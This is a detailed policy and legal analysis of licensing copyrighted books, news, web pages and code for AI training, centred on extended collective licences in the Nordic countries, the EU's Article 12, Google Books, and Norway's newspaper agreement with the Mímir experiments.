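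The settlement in Bartz v Anthropic involved much larger sums. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for an estimated 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book, and the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A $3,000 payment justifies spending a day or two to find an author. But Anthropic was settling a piracy claim, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of a training licence. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to pay rightsholders. Samuelson said in a panel discussion in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026) that the authors' lawyers could receive $375 million, a quarter of the total.

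### Which works count?

Stratton, a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, argues that developers can license professional works without much difficulty. A contract with a single publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, compared with about 190,000 in Books3, a pirated collection that developers used to train large models. News is also concentrated, with fifteen publishing groups accounting for about 10% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages for training language models, and 12% of those in its successor. By December 2024 the press had reported about fifty licensing deals for language models, and the business publisher Dow Jones had signed nearly 4,000 agreements with other news publishers.

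Sag, an American law professor, thinks such deals can never supply a leading model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and he calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce that much text. Few other owners hold large collections with clear rights, and even together they don't have enough text.

Assuming an average book contains 130,000 tokens, all of Books3 comes to about 25 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of what Meta used. Meta would have needed around 115 million books of that length to reach its total from books alone.

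In RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), Samuelson says she is "completely supportive" of voluntary deals between AI companies and publishers but considers a collective licence for all works impossible. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her 2026 paper in PNAS as finding that large publishers may succeed in negotiating licences, while individual authors face substantial transaction costs.

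Stratton would probably agree with most of that. He and Smith both leave non-professional writing on the web out of their arguments, and Stratton calls developers' complaints about it a red herring. Neither claims that a developer could sign contracts with everyone who has ever posted a comment, and Sag and Samuelson don't deny that it could sign one with a large publisher. They disagree about whether licensing the professional works is enough.

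Stratton's best evidence comes from the developers' side. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office that much of the content it could not reasonably license consisted of blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews. Anthropic said that most works are "not actively managed and licensed in any way". These statements suggest that professional works are easier to license, but they don't show that a developer could train a good model on those works alone.

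Stratton also quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable", and concludes that developers can do without any publisher that refuses to sell. This is true of a single publisher, but Meta's claim applied only while the whole collection remained large and diverse. A developer that dropped every unlicensed web page would no longer have such a collection.

Sag's arithmetic treats all tokens alike, although some are worth more than others. Stratton cites reporting that AI researchers value published books and articles above other data because professionals have written and edited them carefully. Sag allows that a newspaper's archive may be a valuable addition. Comparing a model trained with the unlicensed web pages to one trained without them would be far more informative than counting tokens.

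How difficult licensing looks can also matter in court. American judges deciding fair use can consider the effect on the market for licences, so developers benefit if licensing looks impossible and publishers benefit if it looks easy.

### Would an extended licence help?

Much of the criticism of collective licensing concerns organisations that can license only what their members have entrusted to them. Sag and Samuelson doubt that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), the main American organisation for published text, has the rights to license AI training on a large scale. In *Collective Management*, which the CCC hosts on its website, Gervais and Finlay (2026) are more optimistic, calling such organisations "uniquely equipped" to help rightsholders earn money from their works. But as Stephens points out in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, the CCC's first collective licence for AI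 covered companies' internal use of works in AI systems, not the training of models for the public.

An extended licence largely removes the doubt about missing rights, because it also covers non-members. According to Ho and colleagues, Samuelson considers collective licensing infeasible for individual authors "without some intervention". A law that extends the licence is such an intervention.

It does much less to address her other objection, that transaction costs would probably far exceed the payouts. Suppose developers paid $1 billion for 15 trillion tokens and the organisation divided the money by length. A forum post of 100 tokens would then earn two-thirds of a cent. Sag predicts that an organisation with so many claimants would in practice pay only the large owners, and would work more like a tax than a licence. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank,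 also accepts that pooling rights would reduce transaction costs but expects significant hurdles to remain.

An extended licence could therefore make it legal to train on an enormous number of works at a modest cost and still fail to pay most of the people who wrote them.

If, as Stratton argues, a developer can license the major publishers with about a hundred contracts, a government will struggle to show that getting their permission is "typically onerous and impractical". The legal case for extending a licence is then strongest for the works Stratton leaves out. The case for including small publishers may be somewhere in between, especially in a country where a foreign developer has no staff and doesn't read the language.

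### Web pages, forum posts and code

The evidence from books and newspapers carries over only partly to ordinary web pages. Publishers have legal departments and catalogues of what they own, while a personal website may have no named author or working email address. Vuopala's finding about old and obscure works probably applies even more strongly to such pages.

They also lack an organisation to negotiate for them. Samuelson notes that, in the United States, only music has much of the infrastructure that collective licensing requires. Stephens, who expects collective licensing to succeed in the end, counts 36 copyright collectives on the Copyright Board of Canada's website and notes that no field has a true one-stop shop. A frontier developer could easily afford 36 negotiations, but a collective for composers or playwrights cannot negotiate for bloggers.

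Real Simple Licensing, a scheme started by technologists and web publishers, may fill some of this gap. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes how publishers can attach machine-readable licence terms to their content, while a collective organisation negotiates and collects royalties for them. This could make search and negotiation very cheap for the sites that adopt it. The scheme doesn't help with abandoned sites, and a site's owner can license other people's writing only with the writers' permission.

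Forum posts can be easy to license, even though copyright covers every original post and a large forum has millions of authors. Reddit's users give the company a broad right to use their posts, including a right to license them to others for AI training. Google and OpenAI each got access to a vast number of posts through a single contract with Reddit.

This example comes from Sag and slightly weakens his argument, because it shows that a developer can get permission to use a great deal of amateur writing without finding the amateurs. He replies that the number of such platforms is limited, particularly excluding those already owned by the largest technology companies. The people who wrote the posts get no share in the deal unless the platform chooses to give them one.

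Code raises problems that have no close equivalent in a publisher's catalogue or a newspaper deal. Much public code carries an open-source licence, which already lets anyone copy it on certain conditions, such as crediting the author. An AI developer may therefore have permission but no practical way to meet the conditions when its model produces similar code. A large project can also have hundreds of contributors who each own the copyright in their own lines.

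In the EU, a developer may not need to clear many of these works, because people who don't manage their rights are unlikely to have reserved them.

Memorised text is a harder case if other courts follow the Munich judges. A developer cannot reliably predict which pages its model will memorise, so it cannot clear the rights to only those pages in advance. Broadcasters had much the same problem with songs in the 1950s.

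## How a licence comes to cover authors who never signed it

A collective management organisation has authority only over its members' works. It can license other authors' works only if a statute permits it, and that permission comes with conditions.

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive sets the conditions for extended licences. Axhamn explains that EU countries may choose whether to have these licences, but that any country that has them must comply with the article.

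### From a member's mandate to a non-member's work

The process starts with authors giving a licensing organisation a mandate, often by joining a union or society that belongs to it. For example, the Norwegian organisation Kopinor signed its *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) on behalf of the members of more than a dozen associations, including groups for journalists, photographers and composers.

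Under Article 12, an organisation's mandates must make it sufficiently representative for both the type of work and the rights being licensed. A novelist who joined a society in 1995 to collect photocopying money may not have authorised it to license AI training. An organisation may therefore need new mandates from its existing members before it can count them as evidence that it is representative.

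Countries differ on how many authors an organisation must represent. According to Axhamn, a Swedish organisation must represent a majority of the authors whose works are used in Sweden in the relevant field. Danish law requires an organisation to represent "a substantial part" of the rightsholders whose works are covered by the agreement and used in Denmark. Both tests count foreign authors whose works are used in the country.

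In practice, the authorities seem fairly relaxed. In a decision on Copydan AVU-medier, a Danish organisation that licenses films, the Danish Ministry of Culture (Kulturministeriet, 2026) thought it didn't matter that one record industry body had replaced another as a member, because the old body essentially represented the majority of record companies and the new one represented the same companies. The ministry's reasoning relied on which industry bodies had joined rather than on a count of rightsholders.

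A user then has to sign an agreement, and attempts to license Danish news to OpenAI failed at this point. *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026) gives the account of DPCMO, the Danish press publishers' collective organisation. After OpenAI declined to negotiate meaningfully, the culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025. OpenAI refused to take part, the mediator stepped down, and DPCMO turned to the courts. Without an agreement, the publishers outside DPCMO got no licence fee either. EU law requires organisations and users to negotiate in good faith once they start, but it doesn't oblige them to start or to reach a deal.

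In Denmark the organisation then needs the ministry's approval, which Article 12 does not require.

Finally, the organisation has to publicise the scheme a reasonable time before anyone uses non-members' works. It need not write to each author, and Axhamn thinks a notice on its website should generally be enough. Copyswede's *Information till rättighetshavare* (2025), for instance, is a three-page notice in Swedish about its agreements and how non-members can forbid the use of their works. Once the agreement is in force and the organisation has given notice, the user may use a non-member's work unless the author has withdrawn it, even if the author doesn't know about the licence.

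### What Article 12 would demand of an AI licence

The table applies each condition to a licence for training a general-purpose model.

| Condition in Article 12 | What it would demand for AI training |
|---|---|
| The licence covers use within the country | The developer makes the relevant copies there |
| The area of use is well defined | The licence specifies the types of work and the use, such as training a new model or adapting an existing one |
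| Individual permission is typically so onerous and impractical that a deal is unlikely | The government can justify this for each type of work, which is easier for personal websites than for large publishers' books |
| The organisation is sufficiently representative | Enough authors of each type of work have given it mandates that cover AI training |
| Non-members receive equal treatment | A blogger outside the organisation gets the same terms as a comparable member |
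| Non-members can exclude their works easily and effectively at any time | The developer can identify a withdrawn work and stop using it |
| The organisation takes effective publicity measures beforehand | Authors, including those abroad, have a real opportunity to learn of the licence before training begins |

The first condition is the most restrictive for a frontier developer. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers would need different licences in different countries, which would remove much of the efficiency that makes extended licensing attractive. A developer that trained in one country would need only that country's licence for the training copies, but it would have to choose a country that had a suitable licence.

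A licence also has to cover something the law doesn't already allow. For ordinary training copies, that means works whose rightholders have reserved their rights. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, asks whether Nordic organisations comply with EU rules on collective management when they extend licences to uses that copyright exceptions already permit. She considers it obvious that such uses need no permission. A ministry's approval of a licence therefore doesn't prove that users need to buy it.

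### Soulier and Doke

Article 12 exists partly because the Court of Justice had cast doubt on this way of licensing. In 2012 France passed a law to revive twentieth-century books that were no longer on sale. The national library listed these books in a public database. If the author did not object within six months, an approved collecting society could authorise digital editions.

Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the decree that put the law into effect, and the Court ruled in their favour in November 2016. It accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if the author actually knows that someone else is going to use the work and knows how to stop it. The French scheme did not guarantee that each author would receive this information, so an author's silence could not count as consent.

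Under the French scheme, the society got its power when a book was listed and its author stayed silent, whereas under a Nordic extended licence the organisation must first reach an agreement with a user on behalf of its members. But the Court's reasoning about silence applied equally to a Finnish photographer who had never heard of the Finnish licence.

Until the judgment, Nordic governments had relied on a sentence in the preamble to a 2001 copyright directive, which said the directive did not affect national arrangements for managing rights "such as extended collective licences". They took this to mean that extended licences were a way of managing authors' rights, not a limit on them. The judgment cast doubt on that reading, so Sweden and some other countries proposed Article 12 during negotiations on the 2019 directive to settle the matter.

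Article 12 drops the Court's demand that each author be informed and explicitly accepts general publicity instead. EU legislators could do this because the Court had been interpreting an earlier directive, which they were free to change. The legal basis for using a non-member's work is now a statute with safeguards, so the licence no longer depends on assuming that the non-member agreed.

For AI training, much would depend on what counts as "effective" publicity. A notice on a Danish website might reach most professional writers in Denmark, who have unions and trade papers to tell them about it, but it would reach hardly any of the Brazilian or Indonesian authors whose pages a crawler collects.

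### The treaty objections

The EU can amend its own directives, but it cannot amend the Berne Convention by itself. Critics of extended licensing rely on two of the convention's rules.

Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, countries may not make the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on a formality, such as registering the work. Critics argue that withdrawal amounts to a formality, since an author who wants to keep the exclusive right has to send a notice to an organisation. Defenders reply that non-members own their copyright from the start, without registering, and can enforce it against everyone the licence doesn't cover. Non-members also remain entitled to payment for licensed uses.

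The defence is reasonable for a single national licence with an easy withdrawal procedure, but it gets weaker as the number of licences grows. If 27 countries each had separate AI licences for text, pictures and music, an illustrator who wanted to avoid them all might have to find and reject dozens. In *Soulier and Doke*, the Court also considered a burdensome withdrawal procedure incompatible with the ban on formalities. Some French authors who wanted to end the digital use of a book had to act together with the publisher or prove that nobody else held the rights.

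The other objection is that an extended licence is a limit on copyright and so must pass the three-step test. Nordic governments used to avoid the test by classifying extended licences as rights management. *Soulier and Doke* made the test harder to avoid this way, because the Court treated the French scheme as an interference with authors' rights.

A narrow AI licence could probably still pass the three-step test. Limiting it to a defined use and type of work would help make it a special case, and paying authors and letting them withdraw would reduce any harm to them. A conflict with normal exploitation is harder to rule out, because news and book publishers already sell training licences, which a collective licence might undercut. Publishers could protect their own deals by withdrawing in time.

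Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception passes the test, which also helps defenders of extended collective licensing. That exception pays authors nothing but lets them reserve their works. If that is acceptable, a paid use from which authors can withdraw their works should be too.

But this argument works only for the same kind of copying. Wolters Kluwer warns that the licence might interfere disproportionately with authors' rights if it also covered protected text in a chatbot's answers.

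### What Denmark approved

The first approval of an extended licence for AI avoids most of these problems because it covers very little. Tekst & Node, a Danish organisation that licenses written works, applied for it on 14 October 2025, and Kulturministeriet granted it on 8 December in *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven § 50* (2025).

The approval covers supplements to two existing agreements. The supplement for primary schools covers copying protected works into AI tools for teaching or for internal administration in educational institutions. A teacher might, for example, paste a short story into a chatbot to produce comprehension questions. The supplement to Tekst & Node's workplace licence covers copying into AI tools for internal use in companies and elsewhere. An engineering firm might load trade articles into an assistant for its staff.

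The customers for both supplements are schools and workplaces that use AI tools. Neither supplement gives OpenAI or Google permission to train a model for the public.

Both are limited to works by rightsholders based in Denmark, who can individually forbid the use. Tekst & Node also asked for authority to add foreign works once it had agreements with its main sister organisations abroad. The operative part of the decision doesn't mention this request.

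This limit is surprising, because most non-members are foreign and extended licensing was created in large part to cover them. It means that the licence does not cover a Danish teacher who pastes in a Swedish short story. The ministry does not explain the limit in its letter. Perhaps Tekst & Node doubted that it could show it was representative of foreign authors for such a new use.

The letter also says little about representativeness. It states that Tekst & Node addressed this in its application, but gives no membership figures, no estimate of the number of rightsholders and no reasoning. It then reminds Tekst & Node that it may conclude extended agreements only if it represents a substantial part of the rightsholders. It probably does for Danish books and articles, but a decision without figures is of little use as a precedent for a bigger licence.

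The approval runs until 8 December 2029 and still appears to be the only Danish one for AI. In February, Kulturministeriet (2026) dealt with digital copying for internal use in educational institutions. Kulturministeriet's *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretslovens § 50* (2026), dated 9 June, allows the Royal Danish Library to put picture collections online and does not mention AI. Kulturministeriet's approval of the same title, dated 17 July, lets the online encyclopedia lex.dk publish certain literary works under an agreement that does not allow copying in connection with generative AI.

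The two summer approvals require Tekst & Node to tell rightsholders, before anyone uses their works, that it has the power to make such agreements and that they have the right to forbid the use. The AI approval only requires it to state on its website that the ministry has approved it.

### Who represents the web?

A training collection gathered from the web is very different from the material a Danish school photocopies. Suppose a Danish organisation wants to license a collection containing works by ten million rightsholders. The next two tables use invented figures to show how the test works.

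| Type of work | Danish rightsholders | Foreign rightsholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and journalism | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blogs and other small websites | 60,000 | 2,940,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Forum posts and reviews | 100,000 | 4,900,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Code | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All works | 190,000 | 9,810,000 | 10,000,000 |

Suppose also that the organisation has AI mandates from 14,000 Danish authors and journalists, and from another 350,000 abroad through its sister organisations. It has none from bloggers, forum users or programmers. Its representativeness then depends on how the licence defines the field:

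| Field of the licence | Rightsholders with a mandate | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Danish books and journalism | 14,000 of 20,000 | 70% |
| All books and journalism | 364,000 of 1,000,000 | 36% |
| All Danish works | 14,000 of 190,000 | 7% |
| All works | 364,000 of 10,000,000 | 4% |

The organisation easily passes the Swedish majority test for Danish books and journalism. It fails that test for books and journalism worldwide, although its 36% share might count as "a substantial part" in Denmark. It has no real claim to represent the whole collection. Both countries count rightsholders. Measuring the amount of text instead would give professional authors more weight, since a novel is much longer than a product review.

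A bigger membership drive would not solve this, because two of the conditions in Article 12 are hard to meet together. The authors who are hardest to reach individually, such as bloggers and forum users, are also the least likely to belong to an organisation. Small publishers and freelance journalists may be the best candidates for an extended licence, because they have organisations but are too numerous for a developer to approach one at a time.

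An organisation could try to get around the problem by defining its field broadly. EU law protects computer programs as literary works, so a society of novelists might claim to represent "literary works" and extend its licence to code. This would defeat the purpose of the test, because a novelist's acceptance of a fee is no evidence of what a programmer would accept if she gave her code away on condition that users credit her.

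A collecting society can most realistically reach foreign professionals through its sister organisations abroad. On 3 June 2026 the Australian Copyright Agency (2026) signed an agreement with its British counterpart, CLA, that lets each include the other's works in workplace licences for AI prompts. CLA (2026) reports that the agreement also covers public-sector licences. This gives both organisations foreign works for roughly the use that Denmark approved. But the agreement covers only works that rightsholders have authorised for this purpose, and Copyright Agency is still consulting its members about model development.

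Bloggers and programmers would need to build organisations from scratch. A platform such as Reddit would not qualify under Article 12, because EU law defines a collective management organisation as a body that exists mainly to manage rights for the collective benefit of rightsholders and is either controlled by its members or non-profit. Most people who write reviews or forum posts also have little reason to join such a body for a few cents a year.

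### The Danish expert group

Denmark's Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence concluded that national licensing was not enough. The Ministry of Culture published the group's ten recommendations in September 2025. The group included technical and legal experts as well as members from rightsholders' organisations, business associations, the media industry and the Royal Danish Library (Foged, 2025, *Report on copyright and AI*).

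The group wanted an EU framework that would let organisations license AI providers, possibly through multinational or global schemes. It also suggested that countries consider recognising one another's solutions for rightsholders whom no organisation represents. A Danish licence could then cover a non-member's work when a developer copies it in Ireland, but not when the developer copies it in a data centre in Texas.

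The majority also wanted legislation to clarify that offering an AI system makes the works it was trained on available to the public. A developer would then need permission to sell a model in Europe, wherever the model was trained. This would make a European licence far more valuable, but the legal claim is bold, because a model does not reproduce most of the works it was trained on.

The group recommended a specific Danish provision on extended licences for AI, under which a tribunal could settle disputes over terms and payment. Six organisations, including Tekst & Node and DPCMO, had already made a similar proposal for text and data mining, which a member of parliament asked Kulturministeriet (2023) about in May 2023.

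Since a company can decline mediation, the group also suggested a trial of final-offer arbitration for the press, in which each side would submit its terms and an independent body would choose the more reasonable offer. That would deal with refusals like the one DPCMO met, although a licence that one party has to accept is not really freely negotiated.

Other recommendations would strengthen rightsholders' position before they negotiate. Developers would have to disclose what they trained on, and if they failed to do so, the law would presume that they had used a rightsholder's work. If reservations still did not work well by the end of 2026, the group wanted the EU to replace them with a requirement that developers get explicit consent for text and data mining. The Danish Media Association wanted that change immediately.

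Denmark raised the subject with other EU countries during its Council presidency. The Council of the EU's *Summary of Member States' contributions to the Policy questionnaire* (2025) collected their views on licensing in the age of AI, and Wolters Kluwer reports that the exercise showed a preference for extended licensing, even among collective organisations. The European Parliament was more cautious, and its March 2026 resolution called on the Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licences.

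### The Google Books settlement

The United States has no general law on extended licensing, but in 2008 authors, publishers and Google tried to create something similar through a court settlement. The Authors Guild and several publishers had sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books without permission. The authors' case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. If the judge approves a settlement, it binds everyone in the class who doesn't opt out, including those who took no part in the case.

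Under the proposed settlement, Google would have paid $125 million and sold access to whole books, keeping 37% of the revenue and passing 63% on to rightsholders. A new registry would have collected the money for rightsholders and looked for those who had not come forward. The scheme had most of the features of an extended licence, but it depended on a judge's approval instead of a statute.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, while the settlement would have licensed a future business in selling entire books. He thought Congress, not private parties, should decide who may use unclaimed books and on what terms. He also objected that authors who did nothing would lose rights, and that Google would gain a dominant position in unclaimed books. Many of his concerns would disappear,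 he suggested, if the settlement covered only those who opted in.

A statute would answer the objection about Congress, but not the one about representation. About 6,800 class members had opted out of the settlement. Foreign authors complained even after the parties had narrowed it mostly to books from English-speaking countries. Samuelson, the Berkeley professor, objected on behalf of academic authors, who often care more about being read than about being paid and did not think the Authors Guild represented them. Bloggers and open-source programmers could object to an AI licence on the same grounds.

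Google later won the original case. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning and the extracts were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015, so Google never needed a licence for them. The settlement in Bartz v Anthropic also binds absent authors. It avoids Chin's main objection because it releases only claims about past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

The US Copyright Office took up Chin's suggestion that this was a matter for legislation. *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (2015) proposed a limited trial of extended licensing for non-profit education and research, covering books and photographs among other works. The Office then sought public comments, and in 2017 it told Congress that a bill would be premature because the people affected could not agree on how the scheme should work.

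The Office returned to the subject in the third part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It recommended letting the market for voluntary AI licences develop without government intervention for now. If that market fails for particular types of works, the Office thinks legislators should consider a targeted remedy such as extended collective licensing. Under this approach, large publishers would keep making their own deals, and an extended licence would be an option mainly for works those deals are unlikely to cover.

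## What the licence allows and how authors withdraw

On 19 December 2025, Kopinor and the National Library of Norway signed an agreement that lets the library train language models on Norwegian newspapers. Kopinor describes it as the world's first of its kind. Denmark's approval eleven days earlier covered schools and workplaces that use AI tools, whereas the Norwegian agreement covers the institution that makes the model. It therefore has to address what happens to a finished model when an author withdraws, a problem that photocopying licences never had.

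### Training on newspapers

Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that the Norwegian state asked the library for the world's best model for Sámi and for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian. MBL, the newspaper publishers' association, negotiated the terms, and Kopinor signed the agreement. Kopinor's member organisations had given it mandates for AI in 2025, according to its *Årsmelding 2025* (2026).

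The agreement covers text from newspapers published in Norway, but not photographs, trade journals, magazines or weeklies. The library may copy this text into training collections and use them to train general-purpose models, but it may not give the collections to anyone else. A company that wants to train on them must first get permission from the rightsholders, and the library will then help deliver the text.

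The National Library of Norway can give the finished models away. Its *NB-License* (2026), which sets the terms for users, lets anyone in the world use, modify and sell the models for free, so a company can build a profitable product on one without paying the newspapers. The library adapted the licence from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, but explains that it no longer counts as open source because it restricts how people may use the models.

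The newspapers' main protection is a ban on competing news services. The library may not train or share specialised models that can deliver such services. Users of its general models may not offer services whose primary purpose is to summarise, copy or otherwise replace the newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the rightsholders. A general assistant that occasionally summarises the news is probably allowed, since summarising news isn't its primary purpose. Publishers covered by the agreement are exempt from the restriction on users but lose the exemption if they withdraw.

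For all this, the library pays NOK 45 million for 2026 (about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar), and the amount rises with consumer prices from 2027. Neither side can normally end the agreement before 2028, so the newspapers can expect at least two payments. MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) announced on 18 November that the first payment was ready to go out.

This is a large sum for Kopinor, which collected NOK 481 million from all its agreements in 2025, including about NOK 26 million from the National Library.

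### The one-year rule

The agreement also limits how recent the newspapers can be, but this limit is poorly worded. The signed Norwegian text, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), covers publications issued in Norway "opp til ett år fra publiseringstidspunktet" (up to one year from the time of publication). Read literally, this could mean that the library may use a newspaper only during its first year, which is the opposite of what the parties intended. The English translation has the same problem.

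The National Library takes "publication" to mean publication of the model, so a model released on 10 August 2026 could include newspapers up to 10 August 2025, and later models could include later newspapers. Kopinor summarises the agreement as covering newspaper content more than one year old, which is nearly the same rule but does not specify when to measure the age.

If the library trained a model in June and released it in August, an article from the previous July would be less than a year old during training but more than a year old at release. The library could use the article under its own reading, but might not be able to under Kopinor's summary.

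The library has stayed well within the limit. Greger reports that it can so far train only on content up to the end of 2024. This delay protects the newest content, which is the most valuable and which newspapers are best able to sell elsewhere.

### Does the agreement cover non-members?

The agreement automatically covers only publications whose rightsholders Kopinor represents. It extends to non-members if Patentstyret, the Norwegian Industrial Property Office, approves Kopinor as a representative organisation for this area. According to Altinn, the Norwegian government's portal for official forms, an applicant must document that it is representative, for instance with authorisations from rightsholders, and can also submit evidence that it is suited to managing the rights.

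It is unclear whether Patentstyret has granted this approval. In its annual report, Kopinor calls itself an approved organisation for extended licensing in general, but mentions no approval when describing the newspaper agreement. On its website, Kopinor says that its older agreement on digitised books is based on an extended licence, but describes the newspaper agreement only as made on behalf of MBL. But Bergstrøm, who works at the National Library, calls the newspaper agreement an extended licence.

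Without the approval, Norway has a voluntary collective licence with a clause that would allow it to become an extended one. The licence would still be useful evidence about prices and terms, but it would show little about whether an organisation can license the work of people who never joined for AI training.

Greger quotes the leader of the journalists' union as saying that all editorial staff will share in the money, whether or not they belong to the union. Paying staff outside the union doesn't give the library permission to use the work of rightsholders whom Kopinor doesn't represent.

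The parties evidently saw a risk that the extension would fail. If the Norwegian rules on extended licensing turn out not to cover the training, Kopinor and the library split the cost of outsiders' claims equally. Otherwise Kopinor pays claims over any use that the library has paid for and carried out within the agreed terms. The library has to reject claims from outsiders and refer them to Kopinor.

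This doesn't make the copying lawful, and neither did the guarantee that music organisations gave broadcasters in the 1950s. Under this arrangement, however, the user bears part of the risk.

The law may also change while the agreement runs. In March 2026 the Norwegian government proposed a bill to implement the EU's 2019 copyright directive, including its rules on text and data mining. If newspapers did not reserve their rights under the new rules, the library would have less reason to renew. Kopinor has drafted notices that let rightsholders reserve their rights and refer users to Kopinor for a licence.

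### What the Mímir experiments found

The library measured how much copyrighted text contributes to language models before it bought the licence. In late 2023 Norwegian publishers' organisations contacted the government to demand compensation for the use of their works in these models. The culture ministry asked the library to investigate, and the library set up the Mímir project with two universities. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024) is the official report, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments.

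The researchers built a base collection of 40 billion words of text, mostly from the web and other open sources. They also built an extended collection of 82 billion words, including 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control. The rightsholders' organisations agreed to this use.

The team then trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each:

- Four core models used either the base or the extended collection. For each collection, the researchers trained one model from scratch and another starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained primarily on English.
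- Nine models started from the base model trained from scratch and received further training on particular kinds of publishers' text.
- Four models were versions of the core models with extra training in following instructions.

The researchers tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summarising and answering questions. Among the core models trained from scratch, the one trained with the publishers' text scored 6.73% higher on average than the one trained without it. The table shows results for some of the models with further training, also compared with the base model.

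| Text used for further training | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers did well for a source that made up only about a third of the publishers' words. But the models in the table had about 16% more training than the base model, and none of the nine received that extra training on ordinary text for comparison. Longer training may therefore explain part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the fiction model also trained for longer and got worse.

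The core models all trained for equally long, which makes them easier to compare. However, the extended collection also contained roughly 16 billion extra words from other sources, so the 6.73% gain is not only the effect of publishers' text. Much of the extra text was probably foreign-language text that the researchers added to keep the balance of languages.

The result for fiction is awkward for novelists because Kopinor was negotiating a similar agreement for books into 2026. But the result depends a good deal on the tests, which hardly measured storytelling. The fiction model produced more varied text, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for better tests of creative writing.

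The gains nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral instead of training from scratch. The two Mistral-based models differed so little that the researchers wanted further tests for statistical significance. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on so much text that adding more had little effect, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar material. Training the models to follow instructions also seemed to reduce the gap between those trained with and without publishers' text.

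The parties state in the agreement that Mímir established the substantial value of training on protected works. That is fair for models trained from scratch but overstated for models that build on existing ones. A frontier developer that already has an enormous collection of training data is closer to the Mistral case, and might gain fairly little on these tests from adding Norwegian newspapers.

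On 10 August 2026 the library launched its first models under the agreement. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, they were the first in Bokmål and Nynorsk to use copyrighted newspaper text in both their basic training and their fine-tuning. MBL's *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) presented the launch as evidence that Norway leads in free models trained on licensed text. By November the library had made a second version. The best way to find out what the NOK 45 million bought would be to train the same models without the newspapers and compare the results.

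### Withdrawal in Norway and Spain

A rightsholder can withdraw works from the Norwegian agreement at any time. The agreement calls this a "right of reservation", but it is a withdrawal from the licence, not a reservation against text and data mining. A rightsholder who withdraws after the agreement has started can keep a work out of future training, but not out of models the library has already trained.

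Rightsholders can also list articles that the library must remove from its collection, for example because they are defamatory or contain personal data. They update the list every three months, and the library then has to delete everything on it. The library keeps a record of deleted articles, which rightsholders can inspect.

Ending the whole agreement also would not affect models that the library has already trained and shared. The Norwegian wording requires a model to be both trained and shared, so one that the library had trained but not yet released might be affected. The library can also terminate or renegotiate the agreement if withdrawals leave a collection that no longer represents Norwegian newspapers in volume, language, genre and period.

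Spain proposed a much stricter rule in November 2024, when its government published a draft decree on extended licences for training general-purpose AI models. Under the draft, a developer would have had to "cease using" a withdrawn work within ten working days. Wolters Kluwer points out that the draft did not explain how this would work for models already on the market.

The Spanish government withdrew the draft two months later because of strong opposition from authors' organisations. Bergstrøm attributes the opposition partly to a dispute over whether developers had trained their existing models legally. Authors who thought that companies had already taken their works had reason to distrust a scheme that would make it easier to license more of them, and a generous right of withdrawal did not overcome that distrust.

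Norwegian rightsholders, by contrast, had demanded compensation themselves, agreed to the experiments and then negotiated with a public library that wanted their permission. OpenAI or Google could copy the terms of the Norwegian agreement fairly easily, but not the relationship between the rightsholders and the library.

### Why it is hard to remove a work from a model

Deleting an article from a training collection is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, because the model doesn't store articles as separate files. Each adjustment to the model's parameters during training depends on all the earlier ones, so an article affects every adjustment that follows it. Its influence ends up spread across billions of parameters and mixed with that of everything else, so an engineer can't simply subtract it.

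The only sure way to remove an article from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Wolters Kluwer considers removal without full retraining technically very challenging. A developer can instead train the model further to stop it from reproducing a particular text, which researchers call machine unlearning. It is then difficult to prove that the text is gone and not just harder to extract. A filter that blocks the text in the model's answers is easier to build but leaves the model unchanged.

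The National Library faced this problem during Mímir. The base collection included about a billion words of newspapers that the library had used under older agreements on language technology. After seeing the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, and the library could no longer release the models as planned. The researchers removed the disputed newspapers and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones.

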